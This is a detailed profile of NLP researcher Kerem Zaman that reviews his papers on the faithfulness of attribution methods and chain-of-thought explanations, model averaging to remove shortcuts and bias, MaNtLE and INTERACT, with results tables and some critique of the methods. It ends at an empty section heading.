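# Kerem Zaman: From Remote Research with Yonatan Belinkov to Doctoral Work at UNC Chapel Hill

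## Istanbul and remote research with Yonatan Belinkov, 2018–2022

Kerem Zaman is a doctoral student at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill who researches natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Most of his work concerns whether the explanations that come with a model's answer reflect how the model reached it. The ACL Anthology, an online archive of computational linguistics papers, lists six of his papers from 2022 to 2026, four of which deal with explaining what models do.

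### Faithful and plausible explanations

Zaman has studied the faithfulness and plausibility of two kinds of model explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people, or how closely it matches explanations people give. His first paper on the subject was about attribution methods, which score each input word by its influence on the model's output, so the result looks like a text with some words highlighted. He later studied chains of thought (CoT), the reasoning text a language model writes before its final answer.

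An experiment on reading comprehension shows how an explanation can be both plausible and unfaithful. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, and it chose correctly 65.7% of the time. When they replaced every question with an empty string, the model still gave its earlier answer in 64.0% of cases, usually with little loss of confidence. If an explanation for one of those unchanged answers highlighted the key words of the question, readers would find it plausible because people need the question to answer, but it would be unfaithful because the model reached the same answer without the question.

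### Studies and work in Istanbul

Zaman studied computer engineering at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul from 2018 to 2022. During the same four years he worked at PragmaCraft, an Istanbul company, first as an intern and from March 2020 as a software engineer. According to his CV, he built the retrieval and question-answering parts of a search assistant and worked on summarizing Turkish texts. He also worked on a classifier that sent COVID-19 requests at a large Turkish bank to the right department.

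He was on the university's autonomous-vehicle team throughout and led its software group from 2020 to 2022. He wrote path planning and control systems, which the team tested in simulation and on a real car. In 2021, the team won an award for most original software at the Teknofest robotaxi competition.

Two of his research posts from these years focused on generative models rather than on explaining language models. From October 2021 he worked on generative adversarial networks (GANs), a type of image generator, in the laboratory of Pinar Yanardag, his thesis adviser, aiming to edit images from text instructions. One result was a workshop paper on finding interpretable directions in the image generator StyleGAN. These directions are changes to the generator's internal numbers that alter something a person can recognize. From September 2021 he also worked remotely with Tolga Birdal on a replacement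 for GANs that uses Riemannian geometry, the geometry of curved spaces.

Zaman's collaboration closest to his later research was with Yonatan Belinkov, who supervised him remotely from April 2021 to June 2022, while Zaman was at Boğaziçi. Their paper lists Belinkov at the Technion, an Israeli university, and Zaman at UNC Chapel Hill, because he had started his PhD there in August 2022, before the paper came out. The Viterbi Fellowship in the footnotes was Belinkov's. Belinkov later worked on a different test of faithfulness, in which a model unlearns single steps of its reasoning.

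### Why erasing words can mislead

Zaman and Belinkov presented *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* at EMNLP, a major NLP conference, in 2022. They studied natural language inference (NLI), a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "The shop closes at 8pm" contradicts "The shop never closes".

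The standard way to test an attribution method on such a task was to erase words. If the method has found the words that matter, deleting them should lower the model's confidence in its answer, and keeping only them should leave its confidence about where it was. Two scores capture this, with *p* for the probability the model assigns to the answer:

- comprehensiveness = *p*(full text) − *p*(text without the top-scoring words), where higher is better
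- sufficiency = *p*(full text) − *p*(top-scoring words alone), where lower is better

A sentence with words removed is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike anything in the model's training data. The model's confidence may fall because the input is strange, whichever words are missing.

The results of an erasure test also depend on how words are removed. Ju and colleagues compared three attribution methods on sentiment classification, varying only whether the tested words were deleted, replaced with likely alternatives, or replaced with a blank token. By choosing among these options, they could make any of the three methods come out best. Leave-one-out, which itself works by deleting words, did best when the test deleted words. An erasure test may therefore measure little more than how closely an attribution method resembles the test.

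### Translation in place of erasure

Zaman and Belinkov chose translation as a way to change the input and still have a normal sentence. They started from a criterion Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg set out in 2020, under which a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. A sentence and its translation mean the same thing, and a multilingual model can process both. By this criterion, a faithful method should give matching words similar importance in the two languages.

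Take "The shop closes at 8pm" and its German version, "Der Laden schließt um 20 Uhr". The test has four steps.

1. The model processes both versions, and the attribution method scores every word in each.
2. A word-alignment program, awesome-align, links the words that correspond. The English "8pm" corresponds to two German words, "20" and "Uhr".
3. For each English word, the researchers add up the scores of its German partners. If "20" has a score of 0.3 and "Uhr" 0.2, the aligned score for "8pm" is 0.5.
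4. Every English word now has two scores, its own and the one from German. The Spearman correlation between the two lists measures how far they rank the words in the same order, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no relation.

Averaging these correlations (corr) over every example and every language other than English gives the final score:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{c \neq en}\mathrm{corr}\left(\omega_{en,i},\,\bar{\omega}_{c,i}\right)}{M\,(C-1)}$$

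Here *C* is the number of languages including English, *M* is the number of examples, ω stands for the English scores and ω̄ for the aligned scores from language *c*.

The examples came from XNLI, which Conneau, Lample and colleagues describe in *The Cross-Lingual NLI Corpus (XNLI)* as 7,500 sentence pairs with translations into 14 languages. Zaman and Belinkov trained two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, three times each on English NLI data. For the main comparison, they paired English with Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French, on which both models did well.

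They compared eight attribution methods. Four use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with small changes to a word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it): Saliency, InputXGradient, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients. Occlusion and Shapley Value Sampling blank out or add words and record the change in output. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behavior around a given input. Layer Activation takes the values in one layer of the network, here the embedding layer.

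Each method also involves some choices that earlier studies had mostly made without comparing the options. The researcher can explain either the model's top prediction score or its loss, which measures how far the prediction is from the correct label. Several of the methods also return one number for each dimension of a word's embedding, so the researcher has to combine hundreds of numbers into one. Zaman and Belinkov tried the mean and the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squares).

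### What they found

The aggregation method made a large difference for InputXGradient, which had a correlation of .72 when aggregated with the L2 norm and .06 with the mean, probably because positive and negative values cancel in a mean but not when they are squared. The choice hardly mattered for Saliency, which takes absolute values before any averaging. Using the loss instead of the top score usually helped a little.

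The table shows the main results of Zaman and Belinkov for scores computed from the loss. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | Alignment test (ρ) | Comprehensiveness | Plausibility (MAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InputXGradient, L2 | .721 | .298 | .653 |
| Activation, L2 | .697 | .311 | .437 |
| Saliency, L2 | .567 | .301 | .655 |
| Integrated Gradients, L2 | .564 | .316 | .599 |
| Shapley | .274 | .311 | .460 |
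| Occlusion | .205 | .308 | .476 |
| InputXGradient, mean | .076 | .307 | .397 |
| LIME | .068 | .303 | .400 |

The standard deviation across all the methods is 0.25 on the alignment test, compared with 0.01 for comprehensiveness and 0.02 for sufficiency. Zaman and Belinkov concluded that noise from the corrupted inputs obscures the differences between methods in erasure tests. They also noticed that Occlusion and Shapley compare much better with the other methods under erasure, and attributed this to the same noise, which is close to what Ju and colleagues had warned of. However, the wide spread does not prove that the alignment test is right, since a test can separate methods sharply by some property other than faithfulness.

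To measure plausibility, they used e-SNLI, an English dataset in which people had highlighted the words that justify each label. Mean average precision (MAP) is high when a method ranks those words first. The highest score was .655, which Saliency and Guided Backpropagation both reached under the L2 norm. They probably tied because they amount to the same calculation here. Guided Backpropagation changes the gradient only at a component called ReLU, and BERT-type models use a different one, GELU.

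Zaman and Belinkov report in their abstract that different methods did best on faithfulness and plausibility. The difference is small at the top of the table, where InputXGradient trails the plausibility winners by only .002, but the rankings differ more clearly lower down. Activation is second on the alignment test and among the weaker methods on plausibility, while Occlusion does tolerably on plausibility and badly on alignment. The two measures need not agree, because a method scores well on MAP if it chooses the words people would choose, even if the model didn't use them, and scores well on the alignment test if its ranking is stable across languages, even if that ranking makes no sense to a reader. The two measurements also used different data and different models, which may account for some of the gap.

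The paper came with a dataset, e-XNLI, which adds highlights to XNLI in all 15 languages. Zaman and Belinkov ran Saliency on the English sentences, kept the words that scored above a threshold, and transferred the highlights to the other languages through word alignments. To check the results, they and a colleague corrected the highlights in 30 examples each in Arabic, English, Russian and Turkish. Agreement between the automatic and corrected versions (F1, where 1 is perfect) ranged from .68 for Arabic to .85 for Russian. These scores are probably higher than they would have been if the three had highlighted unmarked text. Zaman and Belinkov advise caution, warning that models trained on the data to explain their predictions could learn to explain them poorly.

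### Must a faithful method score aligned words alike?

The alignment test works only if the model handles a sentence and its translation in the same way. Zhao and Aletras (2024) identify this kind of assumption, but do not test it, in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*. When they describe the method, the similar inputs are sentences with the same meaning in different languages.

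Zaman and Belinkov had run two checks of their own. In one, they compared the internal representations of sentences and their translations, and found that these were more similar in multilingual models than in single-language models. In the other, they replaced the word alignments with random ones, and the correlations fell to nearly zero. The checks show that the model represents the inputs similarly and that the correlations depend on the alignments, but a model can still arrive at similar representations by different routes.

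Ju and colleagues had raised this objection to consistency tests in general. When attribution scores differ between two similar inputs, the method may be at fault, or the model may have processed the inputs differently, in which case a faithful method should give different scores. With only two or three possible labels, identical predictions are weak evidence that the model processed both inputs the same way. The predictions in the 2022 experiments were also not always identical. mBERT classified 81.5% of the English examples and 71.2% of the German ones correctly, so its predictions must have differed between the two languages for at least a tenth of the examples.

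The results by language fit this worry. Averaged over all methods, the correlation was between .36 and .41 for the four main languages, but .27 for Swahili, .25 for Urdu and .14 for Thai. It tended to be higher in languages where the model was more accurate (r = 0.83). The test therefore seems to measure, at least in part, how well the model handles the language.

Zhao and Aletras suggest another possible cause, the tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces a model processes. They used erasure scores to compare two multilingual models with ten single-language models in five languages. XLM-R's explanations were generally less faithful than those of its single-language counterparts, and the gap in sufficiency grew with a larger XLM-R. XLM-R's tokenizer split 26.1% of English words, while the English model's tokenizer split 7.6%. When they gave XLM-R a French tokenizer, its scores on French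 moved most of the way toward those of a French model. If tokenization matters this much, a word that stays whole in English but breaks into three pieces in Spanish could get a different score for that reason alone. But this evidence has its own weakness, because the differences between multilingual and single-language models nearly disappeared under softer metrics, which perturb each word in proportion to its score instead of deleting it.

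There is also a problem in the opposite direction, and it seems to me the more serious one for the 2022 ranking.

Under Jacovi and Goldberg's criterion, inconsistent explanations are unfaithful, but consistent ones are not necessarily faithful. Layer Activation is an example. Under the L2 norm, its score for a word is the length of the word's embedding, which does not depend on the model's prediction. That score cannot reflect how the model reached its answer, yet the method received .697, second only to InputXGradient. InputXGradient multiplies the gradient by the same embedding, while Saliency, which uses the gradient alone, received .567. Some of InputXGradient's lead may therefore come from the embeddings and be unrelated to the prediction.

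### Later findings on larger models

The 2022 results cover two small models on one task, and Zaman and Belinkov said that their conclusions might not carry over to others. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, studied the question in seven language models of up to 8 billion parameters. They kept the top 20% of words by attribution score, removed or replaced the rest, and counted how often the kept words preserved the prediction better than a random set of the same size. The old complaint about erasure tests holds for newer models too. For one Llama model on e-SNLI, the top-scoring words beat random ones 86.4% of the time when the researchers deleted the other words, and 42.6% when they replaced them with words from other examples.

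Basu and Chakraborty also give stronger evidence than the .002 margin for treating faithfulness and plausibility as separate. In three models on e-SNLI, they found no detectable correlation between their faithfulness score and overlap with human highlights, though their sample was too small to rule out a weak one. In the six languages they tested besides English, the results depended on the text as well as the language. GPT-2's explanations beat random words 52.4% of the time on native German text and 34.1% on German translations of English reviews, so they decline to rank languages by faithfulness.

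## Doctoral work at UNC Chapel Hill, 2022 to the present

Zaman is a graduate research assistant in UNC-NLP, the natural language processing group at UNC Chapel Hill, where Shashank Srivastava advises him. In his CV, he describes his work there as explainable NLP, interpretability and fairness, and model fusion, which combines several trained models into one. On his home page, he says his "ultimate research goal" is to better understand black-box models, whose inner workings people cannot readily inspect. He was a third-year student in April 2025, according to the page.

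The ACL Anthology's page *Kerem Zaman* lists five papers from 2023 to 2026, all with Srivastava as the last author. Zaman wrote two of them with Srivastava alone, one on testing faithfulness metrics (2025) and one on chains of thought (2026). The other three have more authors. MaNtLE is a method for explaining classifiers, Fuse to Forget is about what a model retains when researchers average it with others, and INTERACT is about how language models gather information by asking questions. The last two do not evaluate explanations, although the main experiment in Fuse to Forget comes from research on attribution methods. Rakesh Menon, another researcher at UNC, co-wrote MaNtLE and INTERACT.

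Zaman also kept up his earlier interest in images. A second bibliography page titled *Kerem Zaman* includes a 2024 preprint, "Optimization-Free Image Immunization Against Diffusion-Based Editing". In 2025, EMNLP named him one of about 50 outstanding reviewers and area chairs, according to its proceedings, ACL's *The 2025 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing* (2025). The main review cycle that year had 13,048 reviewers and 1,989 area chairs.

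### MaNtLE: describing a classifier in words

Attribution methods such as LIME explain one prediction at a time. Menon, Zaman and Srivastava presented *MaNtLE* ("model-agnostic natural language explainer") at EMNLP 2023. They trained a language model to take about ten of a classifier's predictions and write a sentence describing the pattern. The method is model-agnostic because it needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so it works on any type of classifier.

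The inputs are rows of a table. One of the paper's illustrations has a classifier that predicts income:

| Degree | Hours per week | Predicted income |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 29 | $50K or less |
| Bachelor's | 40 | over $50K |
| Master's | 36 | over $50K |
| Bachelor's | 50 | over $50K |

For this table, the explanation is that if the degree is not high school, then income is "seldom" $50K or less.

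Menon and colleagues generated their training data with a program, because training a model to write such sentences would normally take thousands of classifiers with explanations written by people. Each synthetic dataset has five columns, often with meaningless names, and a known rule that links them to the label. A simple rule might be "If fruit color is red, then apple". Other rules join two conditions with "and" or "or", negate a condition, or add a word such as "certainly" or "seldom". The researchers turned the rows into plain text and trained T5-Large, an existing language model, to produce the rule when given 10 to 12 rows. After training on about 200,000 datasets for 25 days on a single GPU, the model could describe classifiers for real tasks without further training.

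Its most likely sentence was often a poor description, so the researchers had it write one sentence starting with each column name ("If degree ...", "If hours ...") and kept the one that best fitted the predictions. They call this procedure PerFeat.

They measured faithfulness by applying the sentence to the same rows and counting how often it gave the classifier's label. They also measured simulatability, the same count on rows that the explainer had not seen. They compared their method with LIME and Anchors on three tasks (predicting income, repeat offending and purchases of travel insurance), using four types of classifier for each. Anchors searches for if-then rules that are almost always right when they apply, even if they apply to few cases. The table shows Menon and colleagues' results averaged over all twelve combinations.

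| Method | Faithfulness (%) | Simulatability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MaNtLE with PerFeat | 72.2 | 55.4 |
| Anchors | 65.0 | 60.4 |
| LIME | 52.7 | 50.6 |

The paper's headline gains, 11% over Anchors and 37% over LIME, are relative differences in the faithfulness column. They also depend on limiting each method to 15 classifier queries, whereas LIME typically uses 5,000 altered inputs for a table. Menon and colleagues defend the limit by arguing that querying a large commercial model costs money. When they gave MaNtLE eight sets of ten examples for the income task, it performed about as well as LIME with its full query budget.

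Anchors did better than MaNtLE on new rows in eight of the twelve combinations. One likely reason is that PerFeat selects the sentence that best fits the ten original rows, and the faithfulness score uses those same rows, so a sentence can score well partly by luck.

The score also measures something narrower than faithfulness as Zaman uses the term in his other work. In the income table, the rule "if hours are above 30, then income is over $50K" and the rule about degrees both match all four predictions. Both would score 100%, although at most one of them may describe what the classifier used. Menon and colleagues note that other researchers call this measure fidelity.

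They also tested the explanations on people, this time giving LIME and Anchors their full budgets. Twenty-three online workers predicted what an income classifier would do, read an explanation, and predicted again. With MaNtLE, their predictions improved in 46% of cases and got worse in 19%, compared with 19% and 31% for Anchors and 15% and 38% for LIME. In a separate survey, 25 people who had at least begun an undergraduate degree rated MaNtLE 3.44 out of 5 overall and LIME 2.16. Some praised MaNtLE's plain wording, while others found it less descriptive than LIME. The prediction task is the stronger evidence, since people can like an explanation that misleads them, but it covered only one dataset. The researchers had also replaced words such as "seldom" with confidence values, because workers in a pilot study found those words hard to interpret.

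On synthetic data, MaNtLE misstated one rule's threshold as 1020 instead of 1014. It also tended to omit one condition from rules that had two. When the true rule required one column to be "no" and another to be "africas", its explanation mentioned only "africas" and presented the result as definite. MaNtLE does not handle raw text or images, so it could not explain the language models in Zaman's 2022 study.

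### Fuse to Forget: averaging models to remove what they do not share

Researchers often average several models' weights, the numbers learned in training, to get a model that performs better. In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) asked whether averaging can also remove things that a model should not have learned. Zaman is the first author. Leshem Choshen, of IBM Research and MIT, had earlier worked on fusing models to improve them. The paper came out as a preprint in November 2023 and appeared at EMNLP in 2024.

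The method is a weighted average. For *M* models with weights θ₁ to θ_M,

$$\theta_{fused} = \sum_{i=1}^{M}\alpha_i\theta_i, \qquad \alpha_i \geq 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{M}\alpha_i = 1$$

A toy classifier shows why this might erase some knowledge and keep the rest. Suppose it adds up one weight for each word in a film review and labels the review "positive" if the total is above zero. Models A and B have both learned a negative weight for "dull", and each has also learned a positive weight for a different meaningless token.

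| Word or token | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dull" | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| token X | +4 | 0 | +2 |
| token Y | 0 | +4 | +2 |

For example, model A gives a review containing "dull" and token X a score of −3 + 4 = +1 and wrongly classifies it as positive. The averaged model gives it −3 + 2 = −1 and correctly classifies it as negative. If only one of six models had learned about token X, the token's average weight would fall to about 0.7 and the total would be −2.3. But if every model had learned it, the weight would stay at +4 and the averaged model would also misclassify the review.

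Real networks spread what they learn over many weights, so the effect needs testing. Zaman and colleagues began with shortcuts, which are superficial patterns that predict the label in training data. They used a procedure that other researchers had designed to check whether attribution methods find the words a model relies on. They inserted special tokens into some of the film reviews in a sentiment dataset. In one version a single token determined the label, and in another the order of two tokens did. They trained BERT, a small language model, on the altered and unaltered reviews together until it followed the shortcut more than 95% of the time on held-out reviews.

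When they averaged two models with different shortcuts, accuracy on ordinary reviews held steady and both shortcuts weakened. With six models, performance on the shortcut tests fell to around chance, while accuracy on ordinary reviews was slightly higher than for the individual models. A single model trained on all six datasets still used most of the shortcuts. When two models shared a shortcut, averaging weakened it only slightly.

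The proposed explanation is that models store shared knowledge in similar weights and unshared knowledge in different ones. To check this, Zaman and colleagues used Fisher information, which estimates how much each weight matters for a given set of examples. For two pairs of models, the overlap in important weights was .81 and .77 on the ordinary task, compared with .69 and .68 on the shortcuts. The overlap was lower for the shortcuts, as predicted, but still substantial, so separate storage can be only part of the explanation.

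### Social bias and memorized text

The second set of experiments used tweets labeled with the age and gender of their authors. Zaman and colleagues built one training set in which men wrote 80% of the positive examples and women 80% of the negative ones, and another with the same skew between young and old authors. Each training set was balanced on the other trait. A model trained on the first became biased by gender, and one trained on the second became biased by age.

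One of their measures, demographic parity (DP), compares how often the model gives each label to the two groups and adds up the differences, so a score of zero means no difference. If a model labels 55% of men's tweets positive and 45% of women's, the difference is .10 for each of the two labels and the score is .20.

| Model | Age bias (DP) | Accuracy | Gender bias (DP) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
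| Biased model | .185 | .877 | .122 | .872 |
| Averaged model | .063 | .871 | .047 | .867 |
| Trained on both datasets | .099 | .894 | .033 | .894 |
| INLP | .076 | .797 | .071 | .871 |
| LEACE | .206 | .874 | .118 | .874 |

Averaging reduced both biases more than INLP or LEACE, two existing methods that remove information about a trait from a model's internal representations. The largest reduction, 68%, was for age on a second measure, which compares how often the classifier recognizes true examples from each group.

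Training one model on both datasets also worked, with less gender bias and higher accuracy than averaging. Mixing the data weakens each skew because each dataset is balanced on the trait that is skewed in the other. It doesn't weaken a planted shortcut, because the shortcut's rule stays the same however much other data the researchers add. Averaging therefore has a clearer advantage for shortcuts.

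The bias results also come from two different averaged models, and a user would have to choose one. Zaman and colleagues gave the age-biased model a weight of 0.3 when they measured age bias and 0.4 when they measured gender bias, choosing the value that suited each. They acknowledge that averaging also brings in some of the other model's bias.

To test memorization, they trained copies of GPT-2 on different sets of 3,000 news texts, with 1,000 texts common to every set. They scored each model by comparing how likely a text was under the original GPT-2 and under that model. The score is 1 for the original model and falls as a model memorizes the text. Each copy scored about .22 on its own training data. On texts that only one copy had seen, the score rose to .48 after averaging two copies, .66 with three and .76 with four. On the shared texts, it stayed between .23 and .24.

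Zaman and colleagues suggest that this could help protect privacy. A company could split its data, train a model on each part and average the models. The averaged model would mostly lose personal details that appear in only one part, but not those repeated across parts. The averaged models still showed more signs of having memorized the unshared texts than texts held out of training, so the method reduces the risk of a leak but doesn't eliminate it.

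Averaging three GPT-2 copies also produced a model that was better at predicting new text. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from over 35 for the individual copies to 30.6 for their average. The original GPT-2 scored 23.5, so averaging undid only part of the damage from overtraining. When the experiment was repeated with BERT, perplexity rose from 5.98 for single models to 6.68 for an average of four. All the experiments used BERT or GPT-2 and simple weighted averages, so larger models or more complex merging methods might behave differently.

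### INTERACT: learning by asking questions

In *INTERACT* (2024), Aum Kendapadi, Zaman and colleagues studied whether a language model can learn about an unfamiliar document by questioning another model that has it. The paper appeared at ACL, another major NLP conference, in 2025. Kendapadi, Zaman and Menon are listed as equal contributors, with Kendapadi named first and Zaman second.

The "teacher" model has the document, and the "student" model has only the teacher's answers. After each question and answer, the student takes a nine-question quiz with the conversation so far in its prompt. The researchers collected 1,347 items: 467 song lyrics, 346 news articles, 214 movie plots, 170 academic papers and 150 images. They sought material from after December 2023 so that it would not be in the models' training data, and discarded quiz questions that GPT-4o-mini could answer without the document.

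GPT-4o-mini's average quiz score across the four kinds of text rose from 47.9% with no information to 73.7% after five questions. The reported gain of up to 25% comes from this comparison, so it is in percentage points and is measured against a student with no information about the document. A student that only read a lesson written by GPT-4o scored 78.8%, and adding five questions raised that to 81.2%. The teacher, which had the full document, scored 90.1%.

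According to the abstract, students starting from nothing sometimes matched the lesson in as few as five turns, but averaged over the text categories, none of the seven models reached its own lesson score in that time. On images, the scores leveled off after the first couple of rounds.

A better teacher made little difference. The scores of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters changed by at most 1.5 points in any text category when a 70-billion-parameter model taught it instead of one its own size. The researchers also tried to predict learning gains from 53 features of the conversations, such as the wording of the questions, but had almost no success in most categories.

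Kendapadi and colleagues conclude that students benefit from asking their own questions and that reading someone else's conversation is no substitute. Their results seem to conflict with this. When they gave the smaller Llama model transcripts of conversations between two copies of the larger one, its scores were sometimes higher and sometimes lower than with its own conversations, but always within 3 points. The quiz is unlikely to reveal much difference, because the student's weights never change and it answers by reading a transcript in its prompt, whether or not it asked the questions. The gains show that the models can ask for useful information, but not that asking for it helps a model learn it.

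## Testing the tests of faithfulness, 2025

By 2023, researchers had devised several metrics for the faithfulness of explanations that language models write. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, compared these metrics on 11 models and five tasks and found that they disagreed on the same models and data. They could not tell which metric was right, because a model's true reasoning is usually unknown. They argued that the tests measure only self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together. Self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but does not guarantee it.

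Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tried to get around this by building pairs of explanations where they could say which was faithful. Their framework, Causal Diagnosticity, counts how often a metric gives the faithful explanation the higher score. They presented it at EMNLP in November 2025.

Zaman and Srivastava took the idea of diagnosticity from *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Guanqing, 2022), which applied it to attribution methods and used randomly generated explanations as the unfaithful ones. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two erasure scores that Zaman and Belinkov criticized the same year, performed best in that study. Random scores can serve as an unfaithful attribution, but random text is not an explanation, so Zaman and Srivastava needed another source of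 unfaithful explanations.

### One answer, two reasons

Their solution was knowledge editing, which changes a fact a model relies on by altering its weights or its prompt. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they make one version of a model in which Rihanna is a researcher and another in which she is a lawyer. Both versions should answer "No", but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not singer" is faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second. To test a metric, they apply it to the researcher and lawyer explanations in the researcher version and check whether the researcher explanation scores higher.

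Diagnosticity is the average result over all pairs, with half a point for a tie:

$$D(\mathcal{F}) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(\bar{\varepsilon}_i,\,\tilde{\varepsilon}_i)\in Z} d_i, \qquad d_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \mathcal{F}(\bar{\varepsilon}_i) > \mathcal{F}(\tilde{\varepsilon}_i)\\ 0.5 & \text{if } \mathcal{F}(\bar{\varepsilon}_i) = \mathcal{F}(\tilde{\varepsilon}_i)\\ 0 & \text{if } \mathcal{F}(\bar{\varepsilon}_i) < \mathcal{F}(\tilde{\varepsilon}_i)\end{cases}$$

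Here *Z* is the set of pairs, ε̄ is the explanation that fits the version under test, ε̃ is the one that fits the other version, and 𝓕 is the metric's score. A metric that ranks ε̄ above ε̃ in six of ten pairs, ties them in two and ranks ε̄ below ε̃ in two has a diagnosticity of 0.7. Random scoring gives 0.5.

The four tasks all follow this pattern.

| Task | Example question | One version | Other version | Answer |
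|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Is Rihanna a singer? | She is a researcher | She is a lawyer | No |
| Analogy | Athens is to Greece like Paris is to: Tonga or France? | The capital of France is Lyon | The capital of France is Paris | France |
| Object counting | How many of apple, dog and grape are fruit? | The dog is a fruit and the apple an animal | The apple is a fruit and the dog an animal | 2 |
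| Multi-hop reasoning | Does Baldwin have more children than Eastwood, who has 7? | Baldwin has 3 | Baldwin has 4 | No |

In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava made the edits with in-context editing (ICE), which puts the new facts at the start of the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. They also tried MEMIT, a method by Kevin Meng, Belinkov and others. According to *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), MEMIT changes facts by adjusting the weights of specific layers and can handle about 100 times as many edits as earlier methods. Zaman and Srivastava could not use it for the multi-hop task because it requires facts in a rigid format.

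They generated the explanations themselves instead of collecting them from the models, because a model may not mention the edited fact.

### The six metrics

Four of the metrics come from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, and each alters the CoT to see whether the answer changes:

- Early Answering cuts the CoT short.
- Adding Mistakes inserts an error.
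- Filler Tokens replaces the whole CoT with dots.
- Paraphrasing rewords the CoT. Here a changed answer counts against the explanation, because its meaning should be the same.

Lanham and colleagues did not intend any one of these as conclusive evidence of faithfulness. They introduced the dots to test whether the extra computation from a longer text would improve accuracy by itself, and it did not.

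The original tests gave a yes-or-no result, but Zaman and Srivastava measured how far the model's confidence in its answer falls. In one example, a model reads that the baseball player Satchel Paige plays hurling. Asked whether he plays baseball, it gives "No" a probability of .96. When Early Answering shortens the CoT to "Satchel Paige profess", the probability falls to .05, giving a faithfulness score of .91.

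Parcalabescu and Frank's metric, CC-SHAP, compares how much each input word contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation, without altering the CoT. It estimates these contributions by masking random sets of words and recording the effect. If "Rihanna" matters a lot for the answer and hardly at all for the explanation, the score falls. The metric works for both CoTs and post-hoc explanations, which a model writes after answering. Parcalabescu and Frank describe it as a measure of self-consistency and do not claim that it measures faithfulness.

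Simulatability applies only to post-hoc explanations. It measures whether a smaller model predicts the answer better with the explanation than without it. (In the MaNtLE paper, the same word referred to predictions on new rows.) The framework puts this metric at a disadvantage because "she is a researcher" and "she is a lawyer" are equally good clues to the answer "No".

### Results

The table gives the published diagnosticity scores for Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters). Each cell lists the Qwen score first.

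| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler Tokens | .828 / .893 | .561 / .810 | .630 / .843 | .682 / .585 |
| Early Answering | .756 / .838 | .534 / .859 | .566 / .724 | .468 / .435 |
| Adding Mistakes | .534 / .427 | .590 / .639 | .614 / .579 | .542 / .402 |
| Paraphrasing | .556 / .525 | .535 / .430 | .425 / .385 | .448 / .525 |
| CC-SHAP (CoT) | .559 / .598 | .318 / .939 | .539 / .506 | .442 / .488 |
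| CC-SHAP (post-hoc) | .554 / .540 | .345 / .898 | .551 / .466 | .438 / .658 |
| Simulatability | .501 / .507 | .501 / .501 | .499 / .500 | .502 / .512 |

Filler Tokens outperformed the other CoT metrics in 29 of 32 comparisons, and its three losses were all on the analogy task. It was also the only metric significantly above chance in every column. The paper says no other metric beat chance on the multi-hop task, which has 200 examples, but post-hoc CC-SHAP's score of .658 with Gemma looks like an exception.

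Much of the difference came from replacing yes-or-no verdicts with continuous confidence scores. On fact-checking with Qwen, Filler Tokens scored .500 with verdicts and .828 with continuous scores. On object counting, it scored .444 and .630. Verdicts often produce ties because both explanations receive the same one. But continuous scoring lowered Paraphrasing's result on object counting from .531 to .425.

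### Why Filler Tokens came first

The standard version of Filler Tokens replaces every character of the explanation with three dots. Zaman and Srivastava also tried replacing the whole explanation with a single "...". Diagnosticity rose from .828 to .948 on fact-checking with Qwen and from .585 to .765 on the multi-hop task with Gemma, but hardly changed on object counting. They concluded that more natural alterations make the metric more robust. For this reason, their next paper, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), uses the single "..." on hinted questions, but it returns to the yes-or-no verdict.

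The improvement may have a simpler cause. The score is the model's confidence with the explanation minus its confidence with the dots. When the same "..." replaces both explanations and both lead to the same answer, the same amount is subtracted from both, so it cannot affect which explanation scores higher. Suppose the model's confidence in "No" is .95 after the researcher explanation, .90 after the lawyer explanation and .60 after the dots. The scores are .35 and .30. If confidence after the dots were .20, the scores would be .75 and .70, and the researcher explanation would still score .05 higher.

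The published figures fit this account. On fact-checking, Qwen's diagnosticity is .948 whether the filler is dots, stars, dashes, dollar signs or paragraph marks. With repeated dots, a longer explanation produces more dots, so the second number differs between the explanations and adds noise.

A score of .948 therefore mainly shows that Qwen is more confident after an explanation that agrees with the fact in its prompt than after one that contradicts it. A metric that used only the model's confidence, without any filler, would do about as well.

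The other alterations can produce strange inputs, such as "Satchel Paige profess", a problem Zaman had also met in 2022 with erased words. When Zaman and Srivastava cut explanations at more sensible points, the gap between Qwen and Gemma narrowed on three tasks and widened on the analogies. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, another 2025 EMNLP paper, also warns against relying on such inputs. It proposes a metric based on activation patching, which swaps internal values between runs of a model to see which affect the output.

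### From the preprint to the published paper

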